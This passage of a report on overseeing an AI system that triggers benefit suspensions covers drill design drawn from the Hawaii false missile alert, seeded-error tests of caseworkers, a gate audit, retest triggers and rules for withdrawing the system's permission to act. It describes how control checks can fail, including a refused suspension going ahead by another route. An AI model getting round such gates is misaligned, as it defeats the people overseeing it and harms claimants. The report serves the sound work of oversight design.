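The software used the same screen and log-in for tests and live alerts, and showed the same confirmation prompt before sending either. The incoming supervisor had misunderstood who the drill was for and was not there to supervise it. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert and took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. The governor could not post a correction on Twitter sooner because he did not know his password.

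The FCC later advised officials not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" in exercises, according to AP's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*. Hawaii's agency decided to tell supervisors about every drill in advance and to require two officers to validate each alert or test. Wiley also found that other emergency agencies usually schedule their drills, and that Hawaii's unusually frequent unannounced drills had made a mistake more likely.

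The benefits agency can keep the drill's date secret from the people it is testing but tell a supervisor and an observer, who can end the drill. The agency can label the alarm as an exercise, which still tests phones, passwords and speed, but is a poor test of whether a manager would dare to stop a real batch. For Batch Stop, the agency could use a more realistic alarm than Hawaii could safely use, because if the duty manager stopped the real batch by mistake, the agency could run it later and claimants would still be paid. A mistake in a Payment Restore drill could send real money to the wrong people, so that drill should use only invented accounts.

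Drills are too rare to measure reliability. After three successes in three drills, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 63%. They are useful for finding particular faults, because a single failure is enough to show, for example, that a phone list is out of date.

### When to test again

A result applies to the system and the staff that the agency tested. Jarmak would repeat the test of people's powers whenever permissions, types of action, execution routes or recovery methods change, and the interviews whenever the users, procedures, interface or escalation rules change. For the agency, that could mean:

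| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or training data | Seeded errors, including mistakes typical of the new version; the gate audit if the system gains new tools |
| New screen or summary format | Seeded errors; the gate audit for every changed control |
| New staff, shifts or quotas | Seeded errors at the new workload; a night drill |
| New permissions, accounts or owner | The gate audit with the owner's account; a drill |
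| New batch program, payment system or emergency script | The gate audit; a drill |

The agency may need new seeded errors when the model changes, even if the new model is more accurate. If engineers fix the duplicate wage entries, the old test files will measure how well caseworkers catch a mistake that no longer occurs. The agency should also repeat all three tests every year, because skills fade and passwords expire without any announcement.

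### When to withdraw permission to act

Jarmak advises deciding before the test which failures would disprove the claim of control, and warns against borrowing a pass rate from another system. In the gate audit, a single refused suspension that goes ahead by any route should be enough to disprove the claim. The AI system should then lose permission to trigger suspensions until engineers have repaired the gate and it has passed the audit again. A 99% success rate is not enough, because every night's batch could use the route that failed.

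For seeded errors, the agency needs a minimum recall and a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the director won't let the system act until a test shows that caseworkers catch at least half of the errors. The whole plausible range for their catch rate then has to be above 50%. Catching 60 of 100 errors just passes, but catching 18 of 30 does not, although both are 60%, because the smaller sample leaves a wider range. After the second result, the agency would have to seed more errors before letting the system act.

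If caseworkers as a group score below the minimum, the agency has to restrict the AI system while it retrains them or gives them better evidence. Taking low scorers off the job, as airports do with screeners, would not be enough, because the system's permission to act depends on the assumption that somebody catches its mistakes.

If the duty manager answers late in the drill but the deputy or the automatic hold stops the batch in time, the agency should fix the cause of the delay. If nothing stops the batch in time, the agency should immediately end unattended runs and run the batch only during working hours until a new drill succeeds.

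Managers will hesitate to withdraw permission if they have no fallback. The ICO suggests preparing one, such as manual processing, and agreeing how long it will last. The agency's caseworkers have 20,000 minutes a month, so at 20 minutes per case they could decide 1,000 suspensions a month from the original records. The other 9,000 claimants would stay on full payment until somebody reached their files. The agency would overpay many of them, and it should work out in advance how many weeks of overpayment it can afford.
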